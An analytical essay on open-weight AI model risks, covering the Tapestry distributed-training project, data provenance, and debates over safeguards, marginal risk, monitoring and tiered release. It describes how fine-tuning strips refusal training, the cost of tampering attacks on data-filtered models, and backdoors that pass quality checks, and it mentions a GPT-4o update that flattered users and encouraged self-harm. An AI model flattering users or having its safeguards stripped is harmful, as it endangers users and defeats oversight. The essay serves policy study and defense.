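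Unlike those maintainers, Tapestry's reviewers can't read a proposed change, so they have to apply each weight update and test the resulting model. The AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small demonstration program, takes a similar approach, merging only updates that meet a quality floor. This would catch an update that makes the model generally worse, but it might well miss a backdoor of the kind Souly and colleagues planted, which leaves a model's ordinary answers unchanged.

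Rollback has limits too. In the example above, the coordinator can subtract the first node's share of the change. But if both nodes have since trained from the merged version, their later updates reflect the faulty update. To remove its influence completely, they would probably have to return to an earlier version and repeat the training.

The first results came on September 1, 2026. Sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, not training data. Participants included Monash University in Australia and BharatGen, India's national AI effort. When one site lost its connection, the others kept training with the latest update they had.

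Other results were less encouraging. When the sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, the outcome was about a third worse. That is a problem because part of the system's appeal is that sites can communicate infrequently over the ordinary internet. The sites were also unequal, as the project expects its partners to be. The Indian site had more computing power and a faster network than the Australian one. It finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from the Australian site, so it gained little from that site's training.

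The Alliance's most relevant result for safety was a failure. After the Alliance trained a model further on material from a particular culture, the model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behavior in open-ended use did not change significantly. A developer who relied on the surveys alone would have thought the training had worked. This supports the members' distrust of benchmarks, and the Alliance deserves credit for publishing it. None of the results in its summary measures whether joint training makes a model safer.

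### Private data in an open project

Tapestry's reliance on private data is in tension with Wampler's argument that people should be able to inspect what a model learned from. According to the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Alliance co-founder Anthony Annunziata has said that open-weight models aren't truly open because their training data is typically hidden. A Tapestry model could have open weights and still be influenced by data that nobody outside one institution has seen.

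Participants at the Paris workshop considered four arrangements for using data: data that anyone may share, data that the consortium may train on but not redistribute, data that stays at its node while the node sends out model updates, and data that a node uses only for its own version of the model. Under any of these, the Alliance wants contributors to state their data's provenance, owner, license, quality and legal jurisdiction, whether it contains personal information, and what others may use it for. Hector Liu, who presented the K2 family of models at the workshop, went further and argued that developers must be able to trace a model's behavior back to its training data, in case a government or community later wants to audit a source or remove its influence.

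A truthful description would tell outsiders much more than most open-weight releases do. But outsiders could not scan the data to confirm the description, so they would again depend on the contributor's reputation, which Wampler wanted openness to avoid. The consortium could appoint trusted auditors to inspect the data at each node. This seems a reasonable compromise, though the scrutiny would be narrower than the public scrutiny he describes.

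Keeping the data local doesn't guarantee its privacy either. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from gradients, the corrections a model receives at each step of training. The Alliance expects weight updates to leak less because each one combines the effects of many steps, but still sees some risk. In the technical pages of *Project Tapestry*, it assigns the problem to a provisional work group on security and privacy. The group's list of techniques includes secure aggregation, which normally lets a coordinator see only the combined total of all updates. That would protect the contributors but make it hard to review or roll back a single update, as Wampler proposes doing.

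Another provisional group is to decide what evidence participants must produce before the project accepts a claim that a model is safe. The data requirements are at version 0.1. The Alliance planned to turn them into a framework for partners to sign during the project's second stage, from September to November 2026. It hopes to train a small base model from scratch by the end of the year. Training a model at the scale of the leading laboratories would start in summer 2027 at the earliest, if the partners can find the computing power, data and money.

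## What do critics of open release say, and how are they answered?

Most critics accept that outsiders find flaws in open models. They object that release also gives the model to people who want to misuse it, and that the developer can do little about this afterward. Most of the specific replies come from the Alliance's 2024 comment to NIST, while Wampler calls more generally for "appropriate safeguards."

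### Safeguards that users can remove

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can switch off its guardrails, and fine-tuning can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safeguards at MIT, searched Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated", two labels for models that don't refuse requests. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, he reported finding some 7,000 models deliberately fine-tuned to have no safeguards.

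The best defenses that developers add after a model's main training last a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or "a couple hundred at best". Each step adjusts the model's weights to fit a small batch of examples.

The figure of 7,000 doesn't show how many people use these models or what they use them for. But Casper also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which found that people who generate child abuse imagery prefer open models, which they can run offline, where nobody moderates the output.

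Developers also can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

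The AI Alliance responds by pointing to the red teaming, fine-tuning and safety tools it recommended to NIST, but says developers "cannot control how others may choose to use or modify their work". It adds that the organization deploying a model is often better able to reduce the remaining risk, because it knows what the model is for. Summarizing a restaurant's lunch options is less risky than summarizing threats from a terrorist organization, and the original developer can't foresee every use.

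This is a reasonable answer for careless deployers, but it fails when the deployer is an attacker, who will ignore the safety tools and train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In its comment, the Alliance distinguishes accidents by inexperienced deployers from deliberate attempts to cause harm, but its proposals mostly help with accidents.

Even careful deployers can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list this among the risks of open release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

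### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers may have more success if they start earlier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that never learned something dangerous resists tampering better than one trained to keep quiet about it. They chose biology that could help someone make a weapon, and tested for it with less harmful questions on related topics. The experiment went as follows:

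1. A language model compiled a list of warning terms from about 24,500 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched the training data for those terms. It kept nearly 92% of the documents without further review.
3. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others. A milder version used a small classifier to rescue harmless documents in the last phase of training.
4. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each model learned from 550 billion tokens, or word fragments.
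5. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the dangerous kind of text, for up to 10,000 steps.

The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best defenses added after training. They did no worse on unrelated subjects, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

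Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 to rent, assuming $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty may be getting good data, since the test questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

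An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers included a relevant passage. Circuit breaking, a second defense that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no defense they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. Attackers who can already find the right passage may not need much help from a model, though.

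Filtering training data seems to work better for scientific knowledge than for behavior such as toxicity or helping with harmful requests. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They say such results are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much data they removed.

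That complaint supports Wampler's case for publishing training data, since outsiders could then judge the filter. But O'Brien and colleagues, who released their models and code, held back their dataset of filtered text as a precaution. A ready-made collection of dangerous documents could save an attacker the most expensive part of the work. Publishing all the data can therefore weaken one of the few protections that remain after the weights are released.

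### How much risk does an open model add?

Critics also fear that open models will help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The Alliance replies that regulators should look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technologies pose. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine, restricting the model achieves little.

This approach owes much to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes their method in six steps, which an invented case of a gang attacking a hospital can illustrate:

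1. Specify the threat. The gang wants to find flaws in the hospital's software.
2. Assess the risk without open models. The gang already has hacking tools and access to closed chatbots.
3. Assess the existing defenses, such as the hospital's security updates.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Does the gang find more flaws with the open model than it did before?
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the addition. The hospital might use the same model to find the flaws first.
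6. State the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk low in some cases, but said research was not yet good enough to measure it properly for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. This lack of good research is a reason to collect more evidence, and it doesn't show that the risk is small.

The US government took a similar view in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had asked for public comment on open weights. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, urged the government in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. In its July report, NTIA instead advised against restrictions "at this time" and told the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The AI Alliance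 welcomed the report and quoted both parts of that advice, so it has endorsed a position that could change with the evidence.

The answer also depends on which models are already available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about four months behind closed ones in September. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the gap at about three months for the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and six for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

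If the public can already use a closed model of the same ability, an open one mainly adds the freedom to remove safeguards and avoid monitoring. Defenders have also had a few months to prepare. But in November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. If an open-weight developer reaches that level first, and other closed developers hold back too, the public will have no comparable closed model, and the open model's marginal risk would be nearly all the risk it poses.

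Marginal risk has another weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk of an attack by 5% over the one before. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. To notice this, a regulator also needs to compare each release with a fixed starting point.

### Whether open models favor defenders

Supporters of open weights say defenders gain at least as much from them as attackers do. More than 270 companies and organizations, including IBM and Meta, signed the letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The AI Alliance is not among them. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban and argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers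 use.

Nvidia, another signatory, then launched the similarly named but separate Open Secure AI Alliance. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the group wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

In a statement from Anthropic the same month, Amodei agreed with much of the letter and said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defense would take years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if open ones face obstacles, though the tests would apply to its own models too.

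The signatories' argument is more convincing for software than for biology. Hugging Face had trouble getting closed models to help investigate its break-in, and programmers can sometimes fix a security hole within days. Nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. A model could therefore be safe enough to release on cybersecurity grounds and still be too dangerous because of the information it can provide about biological viruses.

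The AI Alliance does not object to testing. In its March 2025 comment on the government's AI plans, it called for continued progress on evaluations and threat modeling (AI Alliance, 2025). It disagrees with Amodei mainly over whether the law should impose duties on developers before release.

### Monitoring a model that anyone can run

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and cut people off. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this. Users can also remove the hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-generated. If a separate line of code adds the mark, they only have to delete that line.

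The lack of monitoring is an advantage for some users. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, though criminals get the same privacy.

The reporting channels and bug bounties that the Alliance proposed to NIST should help with faults that honest users run into. But attackers won't report their successes, and victims may not know which model the attackers used. The Alliance concedes that misuse of open models can be hard to track, and says developers may have to look through news reports and social media for examples.

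It also suggests that other participants could do some of the monitoring more easily than the original developer. This is more plausible for very large models. At one byte per weight, Muse Spark Open would need about 816 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most users will probably rent machines from a cloud company that could watch for abuse. Tse and colleagues also think that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. But those are the actors a cloud company would most need to catch, and they may own their hardware.

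Researchers are also trying to identify models after they have spread. They can mark individual copies of the weights, or work out which model another was fine-tuned from. Casper and colleagues still consider this an open problem. Even if it works, it would mostly help investigators after the harm is done.

### Options between open and closed

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) considers ways to get the benefits of openness without publishing a model's weights, whereas much of this debate assumes that a developer must either publish them or keep everyone out. Elizabeth Seger, who led the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, discussed these alternatives that year on a podcast with Daniel Filan. She favors open release in the vast majority of cases and wants alternatives only for the most capable models, when those models could cause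 catastrophic harm.

In the staged release that Seger describes, a developer first offers a small version of the model through an online service and studies how people try to misuse it. It then repeats this with larger versions. If nothing worrying happens, it publishes the weights. If it has to keep adding filters to stop dangerous uses, the model isn't ready, because users would remove those filters as soon as they had the weights.

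Casper also mentions a split release, in which the developer publishes some layers of a model and keeps the others on its own servers.

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | an online service, with deeper access for some researchers | monitor use, add filters, withdraw access | someone must decide who gets deeper access |
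| Gated download | the weights, for approved groups only | turn applicants away | one leaked copy can make the model public |
| Staged release | an online service first, the weights later | stop before publishing the weights | some misuse may appear only after full release |
| Split release | part of the weights, and the rest through a service | cut off the service | researchers have not yet made it secure and efficient |

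Seger thinks these methods could preserve the "vast majority" of the benefit for safety research, since work on the largest models requires expensive computers anyway. One example partly supports this. Filan's colleagues found ways to beat KataGo, a strong Go program, by playing against it many times, which doesn't require its weights. But Filan pointed out that having the weights made this far more practical, because the researchers could run huge numbers of games on their own machines.

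*Beyond the Binary* proposes a system of tiers based on similar ideas. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is valuable to science, only vetted researchers could download it, through an application process like the UK Biobank's for medical data. Others could experiment with it in a controlled environment without direct access to the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to open at all.

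One company's caution achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model, so developers need to use the same thresholds, and getting them to do so is the hard part. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4, a closed model, posed potentially high risks because it might help people make weapons. DeepSeek then released the weights of an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks, though these don't measure that danger.

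Wampler's "as open as possible" is compatible with tiers if "possible" includes limits for safety. But Wampler starts from openness and adds safeguards, whereas the tiered proposal requires developers to show that a model is safe enough before opening it. Tse and colleagues also want more caution before an open release, and say developers should respond to warning signs at lower levels of capability than they would for a closed model.

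Part of Wampler's argument would still hold if a developer withheld the weights but published the training data and code, because people could still scan them. A rich attacker could use them to train a copy, but that would cost much more than downloading a finished model. The Alliance's policy work is less flexible about withheld weights. In its March 2025 comment, the Alliance used "open" to mean that the weights are public under a permissive license, which excludes every option in the table until the developer publishes the full weights. It also opposed export controls on open models.

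### What the Alliance told lawmakers

The Alliance has used these arguments against two state bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In a statement supporting a veto, the Alliance said the bill placed "undue burdens" on open-source development and would make startups more dependent on closed systems. It said it supported "thoughtful AI regulation" but did not describe an alternative. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

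In a letter of June 10, 2025, the Alliance's trade association gave legislators more detailed reasons for opposing New York's RAISE Act (AI Alliance, 2025). It said that developers of open models could not foresee every later use or prevent malicious ones, yet the bill would make them liable for the resulting harm. It also objected to a threshold based on training computation, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. It predicted that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York.

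The complaint about computation is sound, and so is the worry about liability if a developer really cannot prevent the harm. But the letter also dismissed the bill's required safety protocol as "layers of busy work". That is hard to reconcile with a case for openness that depends on letting outsiders check what developers do. A published protocol would give users something besides reputation to judge a developer by.

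New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. These duties don't forbid a company from publishing weights, but a developer that can't monitor its model may learn of an incident late.

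The Alliance was judging the bill as it stood in June 2025, so the final law is not evidence of whether that version would have acted as a ban. But the duties developers now face do not match the Alliance's prediction of a ban. California has had a similar law, SB 53, since January 2026, and Meta, which is based there, still released the weights of Muse Spark Open that October.
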